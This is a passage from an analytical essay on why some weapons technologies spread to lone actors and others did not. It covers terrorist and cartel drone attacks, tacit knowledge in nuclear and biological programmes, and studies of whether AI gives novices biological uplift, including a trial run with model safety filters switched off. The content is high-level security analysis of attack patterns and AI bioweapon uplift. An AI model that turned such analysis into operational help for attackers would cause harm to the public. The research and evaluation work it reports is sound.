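Rassler thought these incidents might be the start of a wave, and within months he was proved right. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018) reports that Islamic State carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month across Iraq and Syria in the spring of 2017, during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, recalled a day early that year when 70 drones were in the air over 24 hours and the Iraqi offensive "nearly came to a screeching halt".

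The campaign faded almost as quickly. In September 2017 there were only seven reported sightings of the group's drones. Rassler gives no total for deaths from the drones, but says there were not many. The drones frightened civilians and delayed an army, which matters a good deal in a siege, but bombs and guns caused most of the deaths.

Some analysts expected the tactic to spread to Western cities. In February 2017, RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* cautioned that Islamic State might not be able to do elsewhere what it could do in its own region, because it had long struggled to carry out terrorism abroad.

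### Assassination attempts, cartels and a graduation ceremony

On August 4, 2018, two drones exploded near President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela during a televised speech in Caracas. Maduro was unhurt, and the government said the blasts had injured seven soldiers. A man who said he had helped organise the attack later told CNN that the plotters had practised in Colombia. In 2022 a Venezuelan court convicted 17 people, including an opposition politician, in a trial that the opposition considered unjust. If even half of those convicted took part, the attack was carried out by an organised group or something close to one.

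In November 2021 drones attacked the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Guards shot down two, but a third got through and injured at least six of his bodyguards. Nobody claimed responsibility, and officials suspected militias with ties to Iran. Such militias could get help from a government, so this attack is weaker evidence than the one in Caracas of what people can do with drones bought in a shop.

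Criminals have used drones far more often than assassins have. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks with drone-dropped explosives in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. These counts include only the attacks the army learned of, so the true numbers may be higher. Cartels aimed many of the attacks at rival gangs, at soldiers or at villagers they wanted to drive out. In August 2024 the army acknowledged for the first time that such attacks had killed some of its soldiers. In Colombia, where armed groups mix insurgency with drug trafficking, a drone attack in August 2025 helped bring down a police helicopter, and 13 officers died.

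At least one attack was much deadlier. In October 2023, drones struck a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The health ministry counted 89 dead and 277 injured. The government blamed armed groups with foreign support. No group claimed responsibility, but the attackers were almost certainly an organised force in the civil war.

### Weapons from a consumer market

Gormley had good reason to think that integration was the hardest part. Electronics companies later did the integration themselves and sold the result to photographers. A group that buys a finished drone gets the benefit of years of engineering and needs little skill to use it. Card's *Terror from Above* (2018) describes an experiment in which passers-by could fly a small drone with a phone after three minutes of instruction from researchers. One analyst whom Rassler quotes thought Islamic State was "no more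 sophisticated than your average hobbyist" with drones.

Civilian customers also fund the improvements. Film-makers, farmers and surveyors want drones that fly longer and are easier to steer, so companies compete to make them. An armed group can then buy the improved models without doing any research, whereas Aum Shinrikyo had to fund every advance in its own laboratories. Chávez and Swed argue in *Off The Shelf* that commercial drones have given airpower to armed groups that could never have afforded an air force.

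Drones also let people learn from failure. Islamic State's pilots could fly every day, and when they lost an aircraft, they could watch the recording and try again. The group had tax revenue and could easily afford the losses.

A single drone is easy to get, but a bombing campaign still takes an organisation. Islamic State bought its drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers used firms in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh to move money and equipment for the group. Rassler thinks it planned for at least a year before the campaign began, and he credits much of its success to centralised, bureaucratic manufacturing. The group also had wartime supplies of munitions. When he surveyed terrorist groups in 2016, the four with continuing drone programmes all held territory, and three had existed for more than a decade.

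Governments can lock up fissile material because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it, but they can't easily cut off the supply of drones, which millions of consumers have legitimate uses for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested in 2017 that manufacturers should check their customers' identities, report large orders and limit where drones can fly. He accepted that people can defeat any such safeguard. Reports of large orders might expose a buyer like Islamic State, but they would not distinguish an attacker who buys a single drone from other customers.

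### Slaughterbots

Russell made those suggestions while promoting *Slaughterbots*, a short film released in November 2017. He produced it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. In the film, a company's chief executive presents a tiny drone that recognises faces and kills without a human pilot, and swarms of these drones then murder politicians and activists. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by Russell's research centre, CHAI, says the film highlighted the danger of such swarms in "targeted assassinations and terrorist attacks".

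The drones on screen were computer-generated, but Russell meant the warning as a forecast. In an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Crowder 2017), he said that building such weapons would need good engineering but no research breakthroughs, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in less than two years. He said that people who thought it was decades away either did not know what they were talking about or did not believe what they were saying.

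Russell's claims in the interview about who would use autonomous weapons were more cautious than the film's. He expected it to become easier for non-state groups to make them in small quantities, but saw little reason to do so: "if you're making small quantities, you may as well pilot them yourself." He thought autonomy would be necessary only to launch tens of thousands.

That distinction has held up well. No terrorist or criminal is publicly known to have killed people with an autonomous swarm. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones with some ability to follow a target unaided, so Russell was right that the technology was close. But President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones Ukraine used to attack Russian air bases in June 2025 had its own pilot. If a government at war still found it practical to use that many pilots, a small cell with a handful of drones does not need a swarm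 that flies itself.

### What individuals have done

Rassler's 2016 study reviewed 13 cases involving individuals or very small groups. Some had only shown an interest in drones, and none was believed to have carried out an attack with an armed one. This is less reassuring than it sounds. Even if all 13 had been serious attempts with a one-in-five chance of success each, the probability that every one would fail would have been

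$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$$

or about one in eighteen. As several never got as far as an attempt, the record to 2016 could not rule out quite a high success rate. It is better evidence that few individuals were trying.

The best known of the 13 was Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate from Massachusetts who planned to attack the Pentagon and the US Capitol with model aircraft carrying explosives. He believed he was working for al-Qaeda, but he was dealing only with the FBI, which supplied the explosives. The FBI arrested him in September 2011, and he received a 17-year sentence in 2012. In November 2024 agents arrested a 24-year-old man in Tennessee on charges of trying to blow up a Nashville electricity substation with a drone. He too had confided in undercover FBI employees and relied on them for explosives. Neither man was ever close to causing harm, because the government controlled the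 explosives, the part of the weapon he could not buy in a shop. The cases show intent, but it is hard to know what either man would have managed alone.

Scouting with a drone is simpler than attacking with one. On July 13, 2024, Thomas Crooks flew a drone near the site in Butler, Pennsylvania, where Donald Trump was due to speak. FBI director Christopher Wray told a House committee that Crooks flew it for around 11 minutes, about two hours before the speech. The drone may have helped him, but he carried out the attack with a rifle, killing one spectator and wounding Trump and two other people. Investigators also found home-made explosive devices in his car, which he had not used.

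Individuals have also caused disruption, sometimes without meaning to. In 2013 a drone flew onto the stage at a campaign event for the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and in January 2015 another crashed on the White House lawn. Neither hurt anyone. In December 2018, reports of drones near London's Gatwick Airport caused about 1,000 flights to be cancelled or diverted, affecting some 140,000 passengers. The police closed the case without identifying a culprit, so it is not known whether a lone actor was responsible. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a drone that a man was flying to look at the damage hit a firefighting plane and put it out of service for several days.

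The nearest thing to a successful armed drone attack by an individual arose from a private quarrel. US prosecutors said that a Pennsylvania man had used a drone in 2019 to drop explosives near his former girlfriend's home. Nobody was hurt, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to five years in prison for offences involving home-made bombs, guns and an unregistered drone. He apparently acted without an organisation, so his case is a counterexample to the claim that individuals cannot arm a drone. No lone actor is publicly known to have killed anyone with a drone.

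### Why they have done less than people feared

A drone is only part of a weapon. Islamic State and the Mexican cartels already had explosives, and people who knew how to handle them, before they bought their first quadcopters. A person acting alone usually has neither, and looking for them brought Ferdaus and the Tennessee suspect into contact with the FBI. Someone acting alone can practise flying in a park but cannot practise an attack there, and so largely lacks one of the advantages that groups have.

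The other reason is that an individual seldom needs a drone. RAND's argument about cheaper weapons applies better to lone actors than to groups. Islamic State was fighting an army whose positions it could not easily reach on the ground, and the plotters in Caracas wanted to reach a president behind his guards, but a person willing to kill strangers can walk or drive up to them. On January 1, 2025, a man in New Orleans killed 14 people, mainly by driving a truck into a crowd, and nobody acting alone has killed close to that many with a drone.

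Crooks's case is some evidence that this second reason matters more, since he had a bomb and a drone and used neither to kill. But it is only one case, and nobody knows why he made that choice.

Card thought RAND had overlooked terrorists' desire to send a message, which may lead them to accept extra difficulty to strike a famous, well-protected target. A drone attack on a head of state during a live broadcast fits this reasoning, and one happened in Caracas within months of his article. Card's argument should concern anyone who protects presidents, but it applies only to the small number of attackers who insist on such a target.

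### The cases of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, federal agents arrested a 19-year-old former member of the Michigan National Guard, who they said was planning a mass shooting at an army site near Detroit on behalf of Islamic State. The Justice Department said he had just launched a drone near the site in support of the plan. Undercover officers had been talking to him for months. In October, Belgian police detained three young people in Antwerp. Prosecutors said they were investigating a jihadist plot to attack politicians with a drone carrying explosives. The prime minister, Bart De Wever, was reportedly among the targets.

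The largest alleged plot was against a cage-fighting show at the White House on June 14, 2026. A grand jury in Ohio charged eight men with conspiring to commit murder and to support terrorists (Smyth and Tucker, *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House*, 2026). One defendant told investigators that they had planned to combine explosive drones with gunfire. Officials said the men believed fringe conspiracy theories and hoped to destabilise the government. Prosecutors likewise described a plan to use drones and snipers (ABC News, *Total of 8 suspects now indicted in alleged plot*, 2026).

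Eight people would count as a small cell, but more may have been involved, because the indictment describes online groups that sorted participants into tiers. The most worrying detail is that the group had allegedly begun to collect explosives along with its drones and guns, whereas Ferdaus had to get his explosives from the FBI. Prosecutors date the start of the plot to May, so the group had about six weeks at most to prepare. Gormley had thought the aircraft alone would take two years of work.

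But these are allegations, and the court records do not make clear how close the men were to being able to carry out the plan. Law enforcement learned of the threat four days before the event. The speed of the plot could mean that drones have made such attacks easy to prepare, or that the men had made little progress in preparing one.

The recent cases suggest that would-be attackers now think of a drone as ordinary equipment. In the Michigan and White House cases, the drone was meant to accompany guns, much as it did in Butler. Nobody has reported a death from any of the three drone plots of 2025 and 2026. These plots are a reason to expect more attempts by individuals and small cells, and they make it more likely that one will eventually kill somebody. They don't yet show that a drone lets a lone actor do more harm than a rifle or a truck would.

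### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Miasnikov, 2004: the threat from terrorist drones will grow | Hundreds of attacks by groups; mostly plots and scouting by individuals | *Held for groups only* |
| Gormley, about 2005: low probability "at present" | No armed drone attack by terrorists for about ten years, then many | Right at the time |
| RAND, 2008: a niche threat, pursued occasionally | Frequent use by groups abroad; no deaths from a terrorist drone attack in the United States | Too low for groups, right so far for individuals |
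| RAND, *Armed and Dangerous?*: mass use by adversaries unlikely | Mass use by both sides in Ukraine | Wrong |
| RANE, 2017: Islamic State may not manage it elsewhere | No known drone killing by its followers in the West | Right so far |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017: autonomous swarms for terrorists and assassins | None known | *Cannot be scored* |
| Rassler, 2018: more groups, more places, several drones at once | Venezuela, Mexico, Colombia and elsewhere | *Held for groups only* |

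RAND's 2008 forecast was careful but went wrong. Its reasoning from cost was sound at the prices of the day but, as Card pointed out, did not allow for the commercial market that was about to make drones cheap and simple. However, the forecast concerned attacks on the United States, and it has held up there. Even abroad, drones have mostly added to bombs and guns without replacing them, as RAND expected.

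The cautious forecasters made roughly the opposite mistake to the nuclear and biological alarmists. They looked at how hard drones were to build and underestimated how quickly others would make them easy to buy. The same could happen again. *On the Horizon*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that innovations from the war in Ukraine are further lowering the barriers for violent extremists, particularly to using more drones and flying them farther. It may well be right about groups, which have so far copied each other's methods quickly.

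RAND's advice has held up better than its forecast. It recommended police work and limits on the spread of the technology over costly defences around particular targets. The limits did not stop Islamic State from buying drones, but in the United States the known bomb plots were stopped before any drone reached its target, mainly by investigators. They have had the most success with people who discussed their plans with strangers, and a lone actor who already has explosives and tells nobody would be much harder to find.

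## Why some weapons spread to individuals and others did not

The five technologies prompted similar warnings but have had very different histories. The table compares them on the conditions that forecasters and their critics mention most often.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Cyber | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the knowledge be written down? | The principles, yes; much of the practical skill, no | Largely, for a trained chemist | Only in part | Yes, and anyone can copy the code itself | Buyers hardly need it |
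| Is a scarce or controlled material needed? | Yes | For some weapons | For the most dangerous agents | No | Not for the aircraft, but explosives are controlled |
| How many different skills must be combined? | Many | Several | Several; many on a large scale | Few for theft; many for damage to machinery | Few to fly one; more to arm one |
| Can one practise and see the result? | No | Only at great risk | Only at great risk | Yes, cheaply | Flying, yes; an attack, no |
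| Is a finished product on sale? | No | Poisons, yes; weapons, no | No | Yes, and some tools are free | The aircraft, yes; the weapon, no |
| Verdict | Allison's dated forecasts *failed by their deadlines* | More terrorist attacks after Tokyo: *held for groups only* | A large attack by 2013: *failed by its deadline* | Powerful tools: *held*. Mass death: *cannot be scored* | *Held for groups only* |

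Which of these technologies have "spread" depends on whether one counts access or deaths. Individuals can easily get hacking tools and drones, but not the kinds of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that states have built. The order is almost reversed if one counts the people lone actors have killed, since the Nanjing poisoning and the anthrax letters each killed more than any lone actor's attack with drones or hacking tools. An explanation therefore has to cover both who gets a technology and what they do with it.

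### Skill that instructions do not convey

Tacit knowledge is the most fully developed explanation of why the older weapons stayed out of reach. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and wrote about it in the mid-twentieth century. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris quote his best-known remark, "we can know more than we can tell", in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014). Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), an article in the CIA's journal, that Polanyi was trying to defend the freedom of science. Polanyi feared that governments would take control of research, as he thought Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had done, and he argued that a scientist's skill was too personal for a state to possess.

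In the 1930s, for example, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Lawrence had invented, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from someone who had worked at Berkeley. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the time, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington.

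One person can hold some of this skill, but Jefferson and colleagues describe a collective kind that develops when experts from different disciplines work together. A lone actor cannot acquire that kind, however talented or patient.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and a later generation would have to reinvent them instead of copying them. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the erosion of this knowledge as part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

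MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised the evidence from history and from their interviews with weapons designers in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* During the war the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original bomb. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that computer programs of up to a million lines had not removed the need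 for human judgement.

Dennis adds an American example. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but its first two nuclear tests were embarrassing failures.

The main objection is that these delays also had other causes. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by the war, as Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Livermore's designers deliberately tried something unlike the Los Alamos weapons. The interviews also need some caution, because people whose laboratories faced cuts and a test ban had a reason to call their skills irreplaceable. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, accepted that disagreements over such expertise parallel social interests.

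A lack of tacit knowledge did not permanently stop any of these states either. The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked. Dennis concludes that the lack is a "show slower", not a show stopper, and Mackenzie and Spinardi conceded that their findings did not rule out someone building a crude bomb reasonably quickly. For a state, then, lacking tacit knowledge mostly means delay. Delay matters much more to one person, because most people would run out of money, give up or be caught by the police during four years of failure.

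### The record of the biological programmes

Biology should demand more skill than physics, because living organisms change and respond to how people handle them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argued that gathering the necessary information and expertise had not guaranteed success in past weapons programmes. Her 2014 book of the same title compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum Shinrikyo programmes. In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), four scholars review the book and she replies.

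The American programme lasted almost three decades and could research, produce and test biological weapons, but it never gave the armed forces one that suited their needs. The Soviet programme began 20 years earlier, but by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one. The Soviet government expanded the programme enormously in the programme's last two decades and still got no weapons based on genetically engineered organisms.

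Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the work depended on experience people had built up together, and that their organisations kept disrupting it. When the two superpowers moved work between sites or teams, they suffered long delays and repeated failures. Aum had the same trouble on a smaller scale when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Iraq chose staff for their loyalty to the ruling party. South Africa left its scientists alone, but the programme's director used that freedom to enrich himself.

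The political scientist Jacques Hymans praised the book in a review but complained that it never made clear what counted as success. A weapons programme that disappoints the military may still be very dangerous to civilians. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant and killed dozens of people, and Hymans thought it could easily have killed far more.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that by an effective weapon she meant one that "can produce mass casualty effects" when delivered. She said that an accidental leak was not a weapon, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had both built real ones. Her reply clarifies the definition but narrows the claim. She left out the Rajneeshees' attack, which made hundreds of people ill, because it was crude and meant to cause local contamination. The anthrax letters would presumably not qualify either. Her argument therefore explains why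 small groups have not built what states built, but it explains less about the attacks that small groups and individuals did carry out.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote that biological weapons were feasible but very difficult. Hymans went further, calling the lone terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction in the basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's wording fits the evidence better, since none of the five programmes was the work of a lone actor.

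Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, pointed out that the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failures are a poor test of what genetic engineering could do. The sources are also limited. The Arms Control Association notes that much of what is known about the American and Soviet programmes emerged only after 1991, and former employees may be inclined to blame management for a disappointing project.

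The two hardest cases for this work are Aum and the anthrax letters. Both are compatible with the view that practical skill matters, since Aum's biologists lacked it and the FBI's suspect in the letters case had it. But the letters are evidence against the idea that success always takes a team.

### Whether the skill is disappearing

In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told senators that access to the most dangerous technologies was no longer limited to a few states. Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) opens with his statement and disputes the reasoning behind such warnings.

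Vogel compares two views presented at a London workshop in 2012. Gerald Epstein of the US Department of Homeland Security described the "biotech revolution" view, which holds that materials, information and equipment are spreading quickly and "deskilling" biology, so that people with little training will be able to do work that once required experts. The sociologist Paul Martin presented the "biotech evolution" view, based on case studies that followed particular technologies for 20 or 30 years and found that a new one typically took 35 years to mature.

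Vogel sides with Martin. One of her examples is a 2002 experiment in which American virologists made a poliovirus from commercially available material. Officials feared that anyone could now repeat it. Vogel found that it had depended on practical skill the researchers had developed through experience, and that people without this skill had failed to reproduce the result even with written instructions and free access to materials. Another is the J. Craig Venter Institute's synthesis of a small bacterial genome, announced in 2008, which took ten researchers several years and needed help from three companies.

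But skill that is tacit today may not stay tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This covers both skills that nobody has yet written down and skills that perhaps nobody can. Somebody may later write down the first kind or build it into a machine. Dennis gives the example of a standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it.

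The political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye wrote in 2009 that synthetic biology included "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Revill and Jefferson accept that information and communications technology has partly reduced the need for such knowledge. As of 2026, researchers disagree about whether AI models are reducing it further.

Jefferson and colleagues reply that standard parts do not remove the need for expertise. They cite a study of students in a synthetic biology competition. One had hoped to learn laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because the project left too little time to both learn the basics and apply them. They also borrow engineers' comparison with aeroplanes, which manufacturers build from well-understood parts, although an ordinary person still cannot build one that flies and carries passengers.

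The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. When Jefferson and colleagues published it in 2014, DJI had been selling drones that beginners could fly for more than a year. Most of those customers could not have built a drone, and they did not need to. The example suggests that the change to watch for is the sale of a finished product, which matters much more than the automation of one step in making it, and nobody sells finished biological weapons.

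Another weakness is that nobody has a good way to measure tacit knowledge. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), Vogel argued that existing ideas about it were insufficient for judging threats. She studied scientists from a former Soviet weapons facility in Kazakhstan and wanted a measure of how their skills faded with time. Without a way to measure tacit knowledge, it is easy to apply the theory after the event, because one can say that almost any failed project lacked some skill.

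### Scarce materials

Scarcity best explains why nuclear weapons have not spread to individuals, because even a skilled person cannot build one without fissile material. It explains less well why radiological and chemical weapons have not spread. Radioactive sources are common in hospitals and industry, yet nobody has set off a dirty bomb. Islamic State relied on common industrial chemicals for its chemical weapons, and individuals have rarely followed its example.

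Analysts disagree about what makes biological weapons hard for individuals to obtain. Alex Spelling, another reviewer in the roundtable that Eden and colleagues published, summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley as arguing that certain agents are not very expensive or difficult to acquire, and that the main difficulty is turning them into weapons. But al-Qaeda wanted anthrax and never obtained a virulent strain, so controls on the most dangerous agents may matter more than this implies. The anthrax letters do not settle the question, because an insider would have had both lawful access to the bacteria and long practice with them, and one case is not enough to tell which was essential.

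### Making the parts work together

Dennis Gormley expected integration, making all the parts of a project work together, to hold back terrorists who built their own drones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley came to a similar conclusion about states. The Manhattan Project had General Leslie Groves, who kept political leaders informed and got the scientists the money and materials they needed. The American biological programme had nobody in that role, its funding was unsteady, and its projects kept stopping and starting.

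Some simple arithmetic shows why integration is so demanding. Suppose that a project has six stages, that each has a 70 percent chance of going right, and that all six must succeed. The chance of success is

$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12$$

Suppose an attack requires six stages, each with a 70 percent chance of success. The chance of completing all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. Making one stage completely reliable raises it only to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, while a commercial product that takes care of four stages raises it to 0.7², or 49 percent. These numbers are invented, and real stages are not independent, because a competent person tends to do well at most of them. People can also try again after a failure. But the example helps explain why better instructions for one step made so little difference to some weapons, while the sale of finished aircraft made so much difference to drones.

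A lone actor doesn't have to coordinate colleagues during integration but must personally supply every skill. Having to supply every skill is less of an obstacle for a thief with a copied hacking tool than for someone who wants to damage a power station, which is one reason hackers have stolen a great deal but damaged little machinery.

Neither integration nor bad management can explain why Aum did better with chemical weapons than with biological ones, since the same organisation ran both efforts. The anthrax letters also count against the integration explanation, although their sender attempted something far smaller than a state programme.

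### Few people want to

Perhaps these obstacles seldom matter because hardly anyone wants to kill large numbers of people by such means. Jefferson and colleagues note three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people, by the Rajneeshees, Aum and the sender of the anthrax letters. They describe all three as small attacks meant to cause panic and disruption. That description is plausible for the Rajneeshees and perhaps for the letters, but it fits Aum poorly, because Aum's leader wanted to hasten an apocalypse and its biological attacks were harmless only because they failed.

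Philip Egert, also writing in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, offers a better version of the argument. He thinks terrorists compare weapons in a way that states do not. A group could spend years in hiding working on a biological weapon that might never work, or it could use explosives on a date it chooses and post the video the same day.

Attacks such as those in Oklahoma City and New Orleans show that some people are willing to kill strangers in large numbers, and such attackers nearly always choose bombs, guns or vehicles. Few seem to prefer poison, disease or a drone when these ordinary weapons are available.

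Motive also explains two cases that skill and materials cannot. Many people can use powerful hacking tools, but most who misuse them want money or attention. Millions of people can buy a drone, but an individual who wants to kill passers-by does not need one.

The argument's weakness is that people's intentions depend partly on what they think they can do. Few people would try to make a weapon they believed was impossible to make, so difficulty may explain some of the apparent lack of interest. For instance, claims that biological weapons were easy to make helped interest al-Qaeda in them.

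Eden and colleagues record a disagreement over whether to publicise how hard these weapons are to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants governments to do so to deter people. Montgomery suggested it might be better to let would-be attackers waste their time on weapons that would not work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". Both assume that beliefs about difficulty affect what people attempt. If they are right, the number of people willing to try could grow when a weapon becomes easier to make or merely gains a reputation for being easy.

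### Police and controls

The other rival explanation is that people did want these weapons but the authorities stopped them. The authorities are known to have interrupted a series of drone plots but very few nuclear ones. The explanation fails for Aum's biological attacks, the most important case, because the police did not interrupt them.

Police do not reliably stop people who plan to kill with guns, bombs or vehicles. They could be the main reason for the lack of attacks with more exotic weapons only if they were much better at finding those plots. They may be somewhat better, because exotic weapons take longer to prepare and require more suspicious purchases. But the preparation takes longer because these weapons are harder to make.

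Police and treaties may hinder weapons programmes more than they appear to, because they force people to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, so many analysts consider it weak. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it was more effective than it looks because it drove the remaining programmes into secrecy. Secrecy raised the Soviet programme's costs and made its science worse. Fear of a raid likewise disrupted Aum's work. On this account, law enforcement and tacit knowledge are compatible explanations, because people in hiding find it harder to practise, compare results and keep a team together.

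Hymans concluded from the same book that the main barriers were the ordinary difficulties of large scientific projects, not inspectors, cruise missiles or assassins. But he counted "complete secrecy" among those difficulties, and a programme needs secrecy mainly because somebody might otherwise stop it. The American programme is better evidence for his view. It ended in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it never had to be hidden from treaty inspectors or the police, yet it still disappointed the armed forces.

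### Sorting the five cases

Three of the questions in the table separate hacking tools and drones from the other weapons: how many skills a person must combine, whether they can practise, and whether a finished product is on sale. These questions overlap a good deal. Drones take few skills and allow cheap practice largely because companies sell them ready to fly. The other two questions, about access to written knowledge and materials, separate the weapons less well. Written knowledge of chemistry is widely available, and so are some of the chemicals that insurgents have used, but chemical weapons have not spread to individuals as drones have.

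No single factor explains what people did with the technology. Hackers had finished tools, could practice at little expense and needed few other skills, but they killed few people. The anthrax sender killed five people despite having no finished product to buy.

A combination of explanations works better than any single one. People get a dangerous technology when they can buy or copy it in finished form, or when they have both the material and the practice through their job. Otherwise they have to make it themselves, and may fail because they can't get scarce materials, lack a skill, or can't make the parts work together. Those who do get it will use it to kill only if they want to kill and have some reason to prefer it to a gun or a truck. This explanation accounts for all five technologies and also fits the Nanjing shopkeeper, who used a ready-made poison against a rival's business.

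It ought to fit, because it was made to fit. With several conditions and only five technologies, a rule can account for almost any pattern. Even one question may match by luck. Suppose that a question has nothing to do with whether a technology spread, and that the answer for each technology is as likely to be yes as no. It will match all five outcomes one time in 32. For five independent questions of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is

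$$1 - \left(\frac{31}{32}\right)^5 \approx 0.15$$

The real risk is higher because several answers in the table are "partly" or "for some weapons". Anyone who rounds them to yes or no already knows which weapons spread to individuals, and that knowledge can bias the rounding.

Comparing one technology before and after it became easier to obtain gives stronger evidence than comparing five different technologies. Terrorists achieved almost nothing with drones until they could buy finished ones, and other hackers made their own versions of Mirai once its code was public. Wider use followed quickly in both cases. The Syrian war complicates the drone case, because it gave armed groups territory, money and a reason to want aircraft during the same period.

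The five cases also affect each other. Attackers choose among weapons, so the ease of getting a gun or making a bomb reduces the use of all the others. If governments made ordinary attacks much harder, some attackers might turn to methods they now ignore.

The outcomes could also change. A table made in 2012 would have listed drones among the weapons that had not spread to individuals, and there would have been a good explanation for that.

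The historical record does not show the separate effect of each obstacle. Five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers, and at most five of those have occurred. In biology, the need for practical skill, controls on dangerous agents, the work of integration and a shortage of willing people have all been present together, so nobody can tell from these cases how much the danger would grow if only one disappeared.

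## Experiments on whether AI lets novices do what experts do

Many forecasts about biological and chemical weapons, including those of Neil Livingstone and Martin Rees, treated the need for expertise as an obstacle that had disappeared or soon would. People who now warn about AI usually accept that most would-be attackers lack the expertise but think a model can supply it.

In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the level that its own rules class as high-risk for biological weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was concerned about "novice uplift", where uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI model. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center goes further and suggests that AI tools can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological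 research more dangerous*, cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent thought that AI had already made it meaningfully more likely that someone would develop a biological weapon, or that AI would do so within two to three years.

Early sceptics argued that models only repeated what anyone could find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a complete answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. Researchers can test who is right without waiting for an attack. They give some beginners AI and the internet and others only the internet, then set both groups the same harmless tasks.

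The first such tests in working laboratories were very small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025) compared people carrying out a complex but common procedure with and without OpenAI's o1 model, but had too few participants for a statistically significant result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) called the evidence mixed, because one recent study had found that AI helped substantially with tasks resembling the acquisition of a biological weapon, while earlier studies had found little or no effect. The report added that such studies go out of date quickly because the models keep improving.

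### The Active Site trial

A much larger laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

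The participants spent eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and trained them only in safety and the use of AI. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

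Three of the five tasks formed the core of the work. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). AI made no detectable difference to the main result.

Other measures slightly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants. On the easiest core task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and the AI users who succeeded did so about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work after the first task into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

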